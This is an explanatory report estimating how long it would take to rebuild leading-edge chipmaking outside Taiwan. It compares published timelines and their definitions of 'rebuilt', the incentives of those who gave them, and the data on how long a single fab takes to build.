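# How long it would take to rebuild advanced chipmaking outside Taiwan

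## What does a leading-edge chip plant need, and what is concentrated in Taiwan?

A leading-edge chip plant makes logic chips, the kind that compute rather than store data, using the newest one or two manufacturing processes in volume production. The industry calls the factory a fab and each generation of process a node. Node names such as "3 nanometre" once gave the size of a feature on the chip, but they no longer do. In late 2026, the leading-edge nodes are the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre classes.

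Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, including nearly all of the processors that train and run AI systems. Most of them come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. The island lies in an earthquake zone, and China claims it as its own territory. The United States, Japan and the European Union have therefore spent heavily to attract some of this production. Estimates of how long it would take to rebuild the capability elsewhere differ widely, mostly because forecasters differ on what counts as rebuilding it.

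### From a design to a finished AI processor

Nvidia designs Blackwell, a processor for AI data centres, but owns no fab. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US industry's trade association, estimates that companies with US headquarters have 51% of the chip design market. The foundry, the company that makes the chip, receives the design as a set of patterns, one for each layer. Each pattern goes onto a photomask, a plate that works rather like a stencil.

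TSMC builds chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. The McKinsey Global Institute describes the work as hundreds of tightly controlled steps in a repeating cycle. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the resist. A developing fluid washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the exposed film, leaving the pattern in the film that remains. Cleaning and polishing prepare the surface for the next film. At some layers, a machine also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The early cycles build the transistors, and the later ones build the metal wiring that connects them.

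The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a 13.5-nanometre wavelength. The older machines that still print most layers use 193-nanometre light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, so every new leading-edge fab has to wait for ASML to deliver them.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Because the process has so many steps, even a small failure rate at each one can greatly reduce yield. Suppose a process has 500 steps and each step independently ruins one chip in 1,000. About 61% of the chips would survive. If each step ruined only one in 10,000, about 95% would. Real defects are not spread so evenly, but the arithmetic shows why two fabs with identical machines can have very different costs per working chip, and why engineers keep tuning a process long after the first good wafer.

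A finished wafer is still some way from being a Blackwell. Technicians test it, cut it into separate chips and package them. Ordinary packaging puts one chip in a protective case with electrical contacts. An AI processor needs advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they behave almost as one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, follows three ingredients:

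- the logic wafers, which TSMC makes at its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre classes
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron
- CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the TSMC packaging method that attaches the logic chips and the memory to a common base

Epoch AI found that logic wafers, packaging and memory have all been in short supply since 2023. It also counted some Blackwell chips at the end of September 2025 that had used their share of logic wafers but had not yet received any packaging or memory, which shows how separate the stages are. A fab abroad therefore still depends partly on Taiwan if it ships its wafers back there for packaging, and packaging plants outside Taiwan have their own timetable.

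Replacing TSMC's advanced chipmaking capacity would take more than opening one plant. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the market research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its monthly capacity targets to 165,000 wafers at 3 nanometres and 125,000 wafers for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology.

### Where a fab's inputs come from

To run, a fab needs machines, materials and service firms, process know-how, and trained people. Some of these are much more concentrated in Taiwan than others.

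The concentration in Taiwan is weakest in machines. Varadarajan and colleagues valued the equipment market at $110 billion, spread over more than 50 types of machine. Companies headquartered in the US took 47% of the revenue, those in Japan 26% and those in the European Union 18%. A few firms dominate each important step. One European company took 87% of lithography sales, and three companies, two American and one Japanese, took 70–80% in deposition and in the removal and cleaning of material. TSMC buys its machines from much the same vendors as its rivals do, and the McKinsey Global Institute found that prices for equipment and materials vary little from region to region. But TSMC does have the vendors' support close by. ASML, for example, opened a centre in Taiwan to train people to run EUV machines.

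Many of the leading producers of wafers, photoresists and specialty chemicals have their headquarters in Japan, the US or Europe. Varadarajan and colleagues explain that whether they also produce near the fab depends on the product. Bulk gases and common acids are expensive to ship and many firms know how to make them, so producers tend to make them near the fabs. EUV photoresist has a valuable recipe and is needed only in small volumes, so producers tend to make it near their main plants, where they worry less about leaks and quality. Taiwan has attracted a good deal of bulk gas and common acid production and some more specialised work. Entegris, an American supplier, was building a $500 million plant in Kaohsiung to make wet chemicals and polishing slurries for advanced nodes.

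Taiwan's position is strongest in process know-how, which covers the settings of each machine, the order of the steps, and experience of what went wrong on earlier wafers and how it was fixed. A buyer cannot order this know-how from a vendor along with the machines. The McKinsey Global Institute counts only three companies that make leading-edge chips, and only two, TSMC and Samsung, that do so at scale as foundries. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, and the government wants that to continue. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun told a television interviewer in February 2026 that the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen in Taiwan first, according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026).

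Much of the know-how is in the heads of experienced workers. Experienced operators and equipment engineers keep machines running for more hours with fewer staff. In a cluster, they also spread good practice as they change jobs between fabs, machine vendors and materials firms. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that fab workers in Taiwan produce roughly 30% more per hour than those in mainland China. That estimate assumed a plant making 28-nanometre chips, a process more than a decade old, so it shows the general value of an experienced workforce but cannot be applied directly to a 2-nanometre line.

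Taiwanese officials and executives often say that nobody else could copy the island's chip "ecosystem". TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, argued this in June 2026 when reporters asked him about the clusters that South Korea and Arizona hope to build (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is reasonable for what lies near the fabs: skilled staff, service firms, chemicals and packaging. It does not extend to the whole supply chain. Wu Chih-i, the president of Taiwan's own semiconductor association, said in September 2026 that "no single country" could dominate it (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds*). Rebuilding elsewhere would be somewhat easier because the machine makers are already outside Taiwan.

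### How large is Taiwan's share?

The most quoted figure for Taiwan's share of the world's chipmaking capacity below 10 nanometres is 92%. It comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), which gave South Korea the other 8%. Capacity here means the number of wafers that fabs in a place could process, whoever owns them. The 92% figure is now out of date, and it is hard to reconcile with a later study by the association and the same partner, in which Varadarajan and colleagues put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% of sub-10-nanometre logic capacity in 2022. New Korean fabs may explain part of the 23-point difference, but such a large change in so short a time probably also reflects differences in how capacity was counted.

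Taiwan's share depends just as much on which chip generations are counted. For 2023, the Taipei research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share of foundry capacity at 68% for the 16/14-nanometre class and finer, and at nearly 80% for the generations that use EUV, according to Evertiq. On the wider definition, the share has fallen slowly. TrendForce (2025) gave 71% for 2021, and TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) forecast 66% for 2024, with South Korea at 11%, the US at 10% and China at 9%. The same 2024 forecast had Taiwan's share falling to 55% by 2027. By December 2025 the firm expected the share to fall to about 55% only by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). If the definition stayed the same, the expected date moved back three years in nineteen months.

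Most of the figures from 2026 measure revenue rather than wafers. TSMC took 72.5% of the revenue of the world's pure-play foundries (firms whose main business is making chips for others) in the second quarter, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research put the share at 75% for the third quarter, as Lahiri reports in *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. Both figures are for TSMC rather than Taiwan. They cover both old and new nodes and include wafers from TSMC's plants abroad, such as the Arizona plant that already makes Blackwell chips. High prices for AI chips also push TSMC's share of revenue above its share of wafers. TSMC's share is lower when the market is defined more broadly. Zeng forecast 44% for 2026 in a market that also includes packaging firms and companies that make their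 own non-memory chips.

Figures for Taiwan as a whole are higher and less clearly defined. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the island's share of the global foundry market at over 78% across all nodes. In her February interview, Cheng put Taiwan's share of advanced production at almost 90%, but Focus Taiwan's report doesn't include a definition of "advanced".

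No single estimate of Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity in 2026 is very reliable. A fair estimate is about two-thirds if "advanced" begins at 16 nanometres, and about four-fifths if it begins with EUV. The share at 3 nanometres is probably higher, since Epoch AI credits TSMC with the vast majority of the world's capacity there and most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. Taiwan is not the only producer at the newest node. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip would not appear until the third. A product on sale shows that a process works, but not how many wafers a company can make or at what yield. Counterpoint still thought in late 2026 that Samsung had to improve its 2-nanometre yields to win more orders.

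The dependence on Taiwan is even greater for AI chips. Nearly all of the world's AI computing power comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese foundry, according to a report summarised by the Taipei Times (2026). Nvidia chips account for 60% of that computing power.

### Five meanings of "rebuilt"

Someone who says that advanced chipmaking could be rebuilt outside Taiwan may mean any of five things.

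| End state | What has to exist outside Taiwan | What may still come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One working fab | A single plant in volume production at a leading-edge node, with a yield that customers will pay for | Machines, materials, visiting engineers and packaging, from Taiwan or anywhere else |
| Replacement capacity | Enough fabs to make what Taiwan's foundries make now | Machines and supplies, from any country that can provide them |
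| Supplier cluster | Makers of chemicals and parts, repair firms and packaging plants near the fabs | Lithography and other major machines, and some highly specialised materials |
| Self-sufficiency | Every stage, machines and materials included, inside one country or region | Nothing |
| Frontier parity | Volume production of each new node at the same time as in Taiwan, with process development to match | Machines and materials |

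The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 release distinguishes two of these end states. In one, the rest of the world has enough capacity to replace Taiwan's foundries. In the other, which is hypothetical, each region has a complete supply chain of its own. Commentators often treat the two as the same, but self-sufficiency would require much more, because a country would have to reproduce ASML as well as TSMC, and even Taiwan is not self-sufficient in this sense.

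The five are also not successive stages. A country could have a good supplier cluster around a few fabs but replace only a very small share of Taiwan's output. It could become self-sufficient in chips that are several nodes old. A company could match TSMC's newest node at launch but make very few wafers with it, which would be frontier parity without replacement capacity.

Whether plants abroad can match Taiwan's most advanced ones also depends on what Taiwan permits. Cheng said in the same interview that Taiwan's chip firms will expand abroad only after they have built factories at home and confirmed that they can mass-produce there. As long as that policy holds, TSMC's foreign plants will trail its Taiwanese ones, however skilled their engineers become, and only a rival such as Intel or Samsung could match Taiwan's plants from abroad.

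## How long do the published estimates say it would take, and what does each one count?

Published estimates run from two years for a single fab to two decades for a whole supply chain. The best-known figures come from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a report that Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) wrote for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The longest estimate comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was speaking at a conference in November 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says US Will Take Years to Achieve Chip Independence* (2023). *Harnessing the power of the semiconductor value chain*, a report by the consulting firm Accenture, also gives its estimate in decades. It has no date on its opening pages, but it describes the CHIPS Act, the US subsidy law of August 2022, as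 a bill still to pass.

In April 2025, J.W. Kuo, then Taiwan's economy minister, gave legislators a figure for suppliers, according to TVBS News' *TSMC needs six U.S. fabs before supply chain moves* (2025). Others have given opinions without numbers. Vice Premier Cheng called a large transfer to the US "impossible" in February 2026. David Feith, a former White House national security official, said in June 2026 that nobody could replace Taiwan's role in AI for the foreseeable future, according to Fan's *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (2026).

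| Who | Date | Figure | End state counted | Conditions assumed | Method shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues | April 2021 | 2–4 years | One working fab, of any type | Normal conditions | No |
| Varas and colleagues | April 2021 | At least 3 years and $350 billion | Replacement capacity | Permanent loss of Taiwan's foundries, then an "unprecedented effort" | No |
| Varas and colleagues | April 2021 | $0.9–1.2 trillion up front, with no completion date | Self-sufficiency in every major region | Demand stays at its 2019 level and no new firm fails | Partly |
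| Accenture | Before August 2022 | More than 10 years | Self-sufficiency in one country | None stated | No, a judgement |
| Huang | November 2023 | 10–20 years | Closest to self-sufficiency, for the US | None stated | No, a judgement |
| Kuo | April 2025 | 7–8 years | Supplier cluster in the US | TSMC first completes six US fabs | No, a judgement |
| Cheng | February 2026 | "Impossible" | Transfer of 40% of Taiwan's capacity to the US | The industry stays rooted in Taiwan | No, a judgement |
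| Feith | June 2026 | Not in the foreseeable future | Replacement of Taiwan's role in AI | None stated | No, a judgement |

The cost of self-sufficiency is the only estimate given with its method. None of the durations comes with a calculation, not even the three-year figure, which looks more like the output of a model than the others do.

### The three-year figure

In a short passage about Taiwan in the 2021 report, Varas and colleagues imagine that the island's foundries stop work for a year. The foundries lose $42 billion in revenue, and electronics makers, who can't get chips, lose $490 billion. If the stoppage became permanent, they write, it "could take a minimum of three years" and $350 billion to build enough capacity elsewhere to replace the foundries.

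Varas and colleagues estimate that it would take at least three years to build enough capacity to replace all of Taiwan's foundry output, including the older nodes that go into cars and appliances. They give no upper limit or most likely value.

They do not explain where the three years came from. The only note to the passage concerns the $490 billion loss, and the contents page lists no appendix. Elsewhere they say that a fab typically takes two to four years to build and put into commercial production, and three years is the middle of that range. They therefore seem to have assumed that companies could start all of the replacement fabs at about the same time, and that no fab would have to wait for another to get its machines and staff.

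The $350 billion is easier to explain than the three years. In their work on self-sufficiency, Varas and colleagues estimate that new plants equal to 40% of the world's chipmaking capacity would cost $755–785 billion, and they put Taiwan's share of world capacity at 20%. At the same average cost, replacing Taiwan's share would take about $380–390 billion, which is fairly close to $350 billion. The match may be a coincidence, since the $755–785 billion includes packaging plants and Taiwan's fabs are more advanced than average. But it is plausible that the $350 billion came from a cost model and the three years did not.

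The cost estimate is now too low in any case, because TSMC has kept building since 2021. According to the Taipei Times, the company's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. Some of that money goes to its plants abroad, but anyone replacing Taiwan's foundries today would still have much more to replace than in 2021.

### The trillion-dollar figures

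Varas and colleagues write much more about self-sufficiency, mainly to argue against it. In their hypothetical case, every major region has its own firms at every stage, from design software to packaging, and enough capacity to meet all its demand.

They started with demand in 2019, when world chip sales were $412 billion. They assigned each chip to the place where the finished device was sold, so a chip in a phone sold in Paris counts as European demand even if the phone was assembled in China. They divided the world into four regions: the US (with Canada and Latin America), mainland China, Europe (with the Middle East and Africa), and the rest of Asia and the Pacific. To meet their own demand, these regions would have to build the extra 40% of world capacity mentioned above. The costs by stage are as follows:

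| Stage | Upfront investment ($ billion) | Extra cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Design, design software and licensed circuit designs | 40–125 | 13–45 |
| Machines | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Fabs and packaging plants | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| Total | 900–1,225 | 45–125 |

The low end of each range mostly reflects one local firm for each activity, and the high end reflects three, the number that Varas and colleagues consider typical of today's world market. Some ranges are much wider because extra firms add more to some costs than to others. The cost of fabs depends on how many wafers a region needs and hardly at all on how many companies own them. But each new machine maker has to pay for its own research before it can sell anything, so the upfront cost of machines roughly triples with three firms instead of one.

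Prices would rise by the report's 35–65% if the industry passed the full cost on to its customers. Varas and colleagues do not say how many years they spread the upfront investment over, but assuming about nine years comes close to reproducing their result. At the low end, $900 billion over nine years is $100 billion a year, and the extra running costs bring the annual total to $145 billion, or 35% of 2019 sales. The same calculation at the high end gives 63%.

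The trillion-dollar figure is rough and, in several ways, too low. It leaves out spending by new companies that do years of research and fail, as well as the growth in demand since 2019, including all of the recent boom in AI chips. It also treats Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as one region, so a country that wanted every stage inside its own borders would have to build more than the scenario suggests.

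The report contains some other large numbers that are easy to confuse with this one:

- Full self-sufficiency for the US region alone would take $350–420 billion up front. The lower figure happens to equal the cost of replacing Taiwan's foundries, but it buys something quite different.
- Making all the chips that the US consumes in US fabs by 2030 would cost about $1.4 trillion over ten years, of which $420 billion would be government incentives. This total includes the cost of running the fabs, and the machines could still come from abroad.
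- Making only the advanced logic chips that US critical infrastructure needs would take two or three new fabs, with $40–45 billion of private money and $15–20 billion of public money over ten years. Varas and colleagues considered this an attainable goal.

Later writers have not always distinguished upfront from yearly figures. In a summary of the 2021 report, BCG itself described the upfront investment as "roughly $1 trillion in efficiencies", which could equally describe yearly savings. McKinsey's newer estimate of about $2 trillion to eliminate the most critical US trade exposures covers many goods besides chips.

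These are all costs, which do not translate directly into time. The only long duration in the self-sufficiency model is an assumption by Varas and colleagues that a region's new design firms and machine makers would need 5 to 15 years of research before they had a product to sell. If the region then needed two to four years to build a fab around the new machines, it would have its first entirely home-grown chips after 7 to 19 years. This is only a rough guide, because some of the work could overlap and some of the firms would fail. Varas and colleagues doubted that any region would achieve full self-sufficiency, which they called "more a theoretical concept" than an attainable goal.

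### Huang's decade or two

The "two decades" often cited in discussions of Taiwan comes from Huang, who told the *New York Times*'s DealBook conference that the US was "somewhere between a decade and two decades away" from supply chain independence. Taken literally, that means between late 2033 and late 2043.

Reporters disagreed about what the US would be independent of. Bloomberg took Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to mean overseas chipmaking in general, while Newsio (2023), which carried a CNBC report, described it as independence from China. A longer quotation makes Bloomberg's reading more likely, though even that may be too narrow. According to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Believes That The US Needs “Decades” For Chip*, Huang said that Nvidia's systems have 35,000 parts and that eight of them come from TSMC.

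Huang's figure therefore covers everything that goes into an AI computer, which is even broader than self-sufficiency in chips. If TSMC made its eight parts in Arizona tomorrow, Nvidia would still need the other 34,992, many of which also come from abroad. It is a mistake to quote his figure as the time needed to replace TSMC.

Huang's estimate is also one well-informed person's judgement. The number of parts shows that the task is large but is little guide to how long it would take, because different companies could work on different parts at the same time and the US already makes some of them. The total time would depend on the few hardest items, such as EUV machines, and Huang did not say which items he had in mind. His range is close to the 7 to 19 years that follow from the assumptions of Varas and colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, but neither he nor they published evidence for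 the durations.

Accenture similarly wrote that no country or company could achieve end-to-end independence, "at least not within the next decade". It added that domestic foundry capacity was out of reach in the near term, but did not say how long that was.

When Huang visited TSMC's Phoenix plant in October 2025, he called its first Nvidia AI chip a "historic moment", according to Mickle's *New York Times* investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. One good fab in Arizona is consistent with his older estimate, because he never said a fab would take ten years.

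### Verdicts without a number

Cheng's "impossible" referred to moving Taiwan's existing chip cluster, and she did not rule out building a second one. She was answering a US demand for 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity, and said Taiwan could not relocate an ecosystem that had taken decades to build, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. In the same interview, she offered to share Taiwan's experience and help the US develop a similar environment.

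Her colleague Kuo said in May 2025 that the US "must rely on Taiwan" to expand its chipmaking, according to the Taipei Times (2025). This claim is about whose help the US needs, and it would be true even if the work went quickly. The statement by TSMC's chairman that Taiwan's supply chain has no equal describes the present and doesn't predict how long the lead will last.

Walters, an analyst writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that neither the US nor anyone else can replicate Taiwan's role. His reasons are that new plants cost billions of dollars, take years to build and need strong demand from customers. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't prove that replicating Taiwan's role is impossible.

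At an industry anniversary in Hsinchu in late 2026, Shih Chin-tay, one of the pioneers of Taiwan's chip industry, gave a longer figure, describing the island's strength as the result of six decades of learning (Yu 2026, *Six decades in the making*). Varas and colleagues start counting a little later, in 1974, when Taiwan's government chose semiconductors as a key industry. Both count the time Taiwan took to reach its present position, starting from almost nothing and with much of the technology still to be invented. Sixty years should not be read as a forecast for a newcomer today, which can buy machines that did not exist for most of that period but may still need a long time to learn to use them well.

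### Who gains from which answer

Nearly everyone who has offered an estimate has something at stake in it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 98% of the US chip industry by revenue, and in 2021 it wanted public money for fabs. Its press release on the 2021 report gave the three-year figure immediately before a call for government action. Varas and colleagues argued that $50 billion of incentives would lead to 19 new US fabs in ten years, about twice as many as expected without them. Congress approved a programme of about that size in 2022.

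But the association's members also buy, manufacture and sell all over the world, so they had good reason to fear governments that wanted self-sufficiency. Its April submission listed the value of the global supply chain first among its main points (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021). A high price for self-sufficiency helped that argument. It is less clear whether the association would have preferred a figure above or below three years, because a longer period would have made the danger look worse, while a shorter one would have made subsidies look like a quick remedy.

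Some of the biggest US chip buyers were also reluctant to leave Taiwan. Mickle found that Apple, Nvidia and others placed few significant new orders for US-made chips after a classified briefing in July 2023, because those chips cost over 25% more and were a generation behind. Such reluctance gives companies a reason to describe the move as slow and difficult, and it also slows the move.

Huang also had an interest in trade with China. At the same conference, he said Nvidia would design new chips to comply with US export rules and return to the Chinese market, according to the Taipei Times. If full independence is ten or twenty years away, cutting ties now looks like a bad idea.

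Taiwan's security is at stake as well as its economy, because the US has an economic reason to defend the island as long as it depends on Taiwanese fabs. Cheng was Taiwan's chief tariff negotiator when she gave her interview, and Kuo said that the US "must rely on Taiwan" while Taipei was making its case in a US tariff inquiry. Kuo gave his figure of seven to eight years after a legislator asked whether TSMC's suppliers would follow the company to the US, according to the Taipei Times, and a long delay was a reassuring answer for a domestic audience. But he also conceded that the suppliers would probably go eventually, which he had little reason to say unless he believed it.

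American officials have the opposite incentive, since politicians who want results before leaving office are likely to prefer a short timetable. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, set a goal of 40% of leading-edge manufacturing by the end of the current administration, but this is better read as a demand than as a forecast.

### Which estimates really disagree

Many of the apparent contradictions arise because the estimates measure the time to different goals. Varas and colleagues, Kuo and Huang could all be right. A company could open a fab in the US within four years, Taiwanese suppliers could follow it in seven or eight, and the US could still be two decades away from making every part of an AI computer.

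Cheng's view is also compatible with growth outside Taiwan. According to Converge Digest, BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in 2024 that the US would have 28% of the world's advanced logic capacity by 2032. The US could reach that share without any fabs leaving Taiwan.

Varas and colleagues treat replacing Taiwan's chipmaking capacity as a matter of money and at least three years of hard work, while Walters and Feith think that nobody can replace it, at least for now. Part of the disagreement is about demand. Walters points out that Washington can't create customers, and Mickle reports that TSMC at first lacked the orders to justify the second half of its planned Arizona complex. But Varas and colleagues were considering the loss of Taiwan's foundries, and customers would behave very differently in that case. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the world could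 equip and staff so many fabs at once, and the report by Varas and colleagues offers no evidence on that.

The forecasters also disagree about whether full self-sufficiency will ever happen. Huang thought that it was difficult but that the US should try. Varas and colleagues thought it was hardly a realistic goal. Accenture's wording leaves both possibilities open.

In January 2026, an analyst named Chang told the Taipei Times that the key question was whether the US could develop an ecosystem that sustains itself, with its own suppliers, engineers and research. In his view, TSMC was adding US capacity mainly to meet customer demand, so more fabs in Arizona would not answer that question. Kuo's estimate covers the suppliers but not the engineers or research.

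None of the forecasters in the table gives a date for frontier parity. A future Taiwanese government could quickly drop the policy that keeps TSMC's newest nodes at home, but moving the company's research staff and leadership team would take much longer. About 90% of them were based in Taiwan in August 2025, according to the Taipei Times.

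## How long does it take to build one fab?

A leading-edge fab takes about three years in Taiwan and four to five in the US, from first plans to volume production. Most of the difference comes from permitting and construction, before any machines arrive.

### The stages in order

The company first needs a site. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the requirements. A modern fab can occupy hundreds of acres, use five million gallons of water a day and draw as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It also needs ground that hardly vibrates, an international airport nearby, skilled workers and room for suppliers next door. Singapore prepares industrial estates with power and roads already in place, so a chipmaker there can skip some of the site preparation.

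Permits come next, and in the US the air permit has often been the slowest. The Clean Air Act forbids a company to start building a major source of pollution before regulators approve it. The approval process, New Source Review, often takes a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). The company has to model how its emissions will spread, analyse its pollution controls and go through public consultation. VerWey cites a White House report that put the wait at 12–18 months for some large projects.

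Engineers design the fab during the same months. Builders then put up the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof). Inside, they install the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and the systems that supply power, water and gases. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, with an average of 50 pipes and cables for each machine. That comes to about 100,000 connections.

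The company can install the machines once the temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, but advanced lithography systems take longer, as 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* explains. Engineers then qualify the line by running wafers through it until the process meets its specification. The company then ramps up production, starting more wafers each month as yield improves. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that qualification and ramp-up can take up to a year after the machines are installed. The most advanced chips may take longer because they need more than 1,000 steps and engineers have to transfer the process to the new site and check it there.

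Several of these stages can overlap. Design can run alongside the permit applications and continue after construction starts. The company usually has to order its machines while the shell goes up, because chipmakers reserve scarce ones 18–24 months ahead. It can also qualify a first group of machines while technicians install the next. But the cleanroom must be finished before machines can go in, the machines must be installed before engineers can qualify the line, and the line must pass its tests before customers will accept its chips. These stages form the critical path, the chain of work that sets the earliest possible finishing date.

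### What Exyte's figures measure

The most widely quoted construction times come from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years. Herbert Blaschitz, one of its executives, presented them at an industry conference in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks down the totals:

| Region | Permits and design (months) | Month in which construction starts | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
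|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| US | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

In every region, construction starts in the month that matches the low end of the range for permits and design, so some of that work probably continues for six to eight months after building begins.

All the accounts count from permitting and design, but to different endpoints. Semiconductor Digest, which reported the talk, wrote that the US figure runs until the fab can start wafer production. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* says that Taiwan's 19 months end at "handover". TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025) gives the construction time of a single Taiwanese fab as 19 months, while Semiconductor Digest had given about 20 for the same fab.

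The 19 and 38 months more likely end at handover, which probably means the day the building is ready for machines. Exyte builds the facility, while the chipmaker buys most of what goes into it. When Exyte reported on a plant for Siltronic, which makes blank silicon wafers, it measured progress to a "Ready-For-Equipment" milestone. If the 19 and 38 months also end there, they leave out the time needed to install the machines before a fab can make chips.

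### How the figures compare with independent data

Exyte sells construction services, and Blaschitz used the comparison to recommend one of them, a digital model for testing a fab before construction. SEMI, the trade association that hosted the talk, credits him with expanding Exyte's semiconductor business from €1 billion in 2014 to more than €6 billion in 2023. He knows the subject well, but he benefits if chipmakers think that building in the West is slow and that his company can speed it up. Exyte's article omits the number of projects its average covers.

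VerWey used an industry database of 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. He counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production, leaving out time spent on permits and other preparation. The average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Fabs in Japan were the fastest to build, averaging 584 days, compared with 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas.

Over those three decades, then, the Americas were less than three months slower than Taiwan. The gap is much wider in the most recent decade:

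| Period | Taiwan (days) | US (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 610 | 665 |
| 2010–2020 | 642 | 918 |

In VerWey's data for the 2010s, fabs took 276 days, or about nine months, longer in the US than in Taiwan. Exyte's construction times differ by 11 months, so the two sources broadly agree about the building work. VerWey's data also support the view that Exyte stops counting at handover. His averages are about eight months longer than Exyte's construction time in Taiwan and six months longer in the US, which is a plausible time for installing machines and making the first wafers.

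Southeast Asia was the slowest region in VerWey's data, at 781 days, but comes second in Exyte's. Exyte's data is more recent and covers only Singapore and Malaysia, which may explain the difference.

VerWey's averages are also an imperfect guide to leading-edge fabs because they mix small plants with large ones and old processes with new. The US figure for the 2010s rests on only 22 fabs, so a few troubled projects could have raised it a lot. The data also exclude extensions to existing fabs, which make up much of what TSMC and Samsung build. Size seems to matter, since Taiwan's four largest greenfield fabs, each able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 731 days, or two years.

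### Why the US is slower

Blaschitz has stressed permits more than any other explanation. Entegris' *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence*, a supplier's account of a panel he took part in, attributes the gap to permits and regulation rather than the physical work. Asian countries have standard building codes for fabs, whereas regulators in Europe and the US treat each fab as a one-off and send more questions back to the builder. But Exyte's own figures don't really support this explanation. Of the 19 extra months it takes to build a fab in the US compared with Taiwan, only eight come before construction starts. The other 11 come during construction, when regulation can still cause delays but is unlikely to be the whole cause.

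Tom's Hardware also points to round-the-clock work, which is usual in Taiwan but not in the US or Europe. A large fab takes 30–40 million hours of labour. At 35 million hours, finishing in 24 months would take about 8,500 full-time workers, and finishing in 13 months would take nearly 16,000. A building site can hold only so many people at once, so a company that wants to finish sooner has to use night shifts. It would also have to find enough welders and electricians, which may be difficult in Arizona.

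Semiconductor Digest's report of the talk puts more weight on experience. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains because the contractors have built the same thing many times and don't need the detail. VerWey's data fit this explanation. The number of new US fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, and construction time rose by 38%. China built 75 new fabs in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell from 747 days to 675. These figures cannot separate the effect of practice from changes in size or regulation, but if practice matters, the fifth fab on an American site should take less time to build than the first.

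### What has changed in US permitting since 2024

The best-known change is the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023*, which President Biden signed in October 2024. It exempts many subsidised fabs from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Full studies took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, so the exemption looks significant. According to CongressDocket, a project can qualify if work began by the end of 2024, if its federal aid consists of loans or loan guarantees, or if other federal aid covers no more than 10% of its estimated cost.

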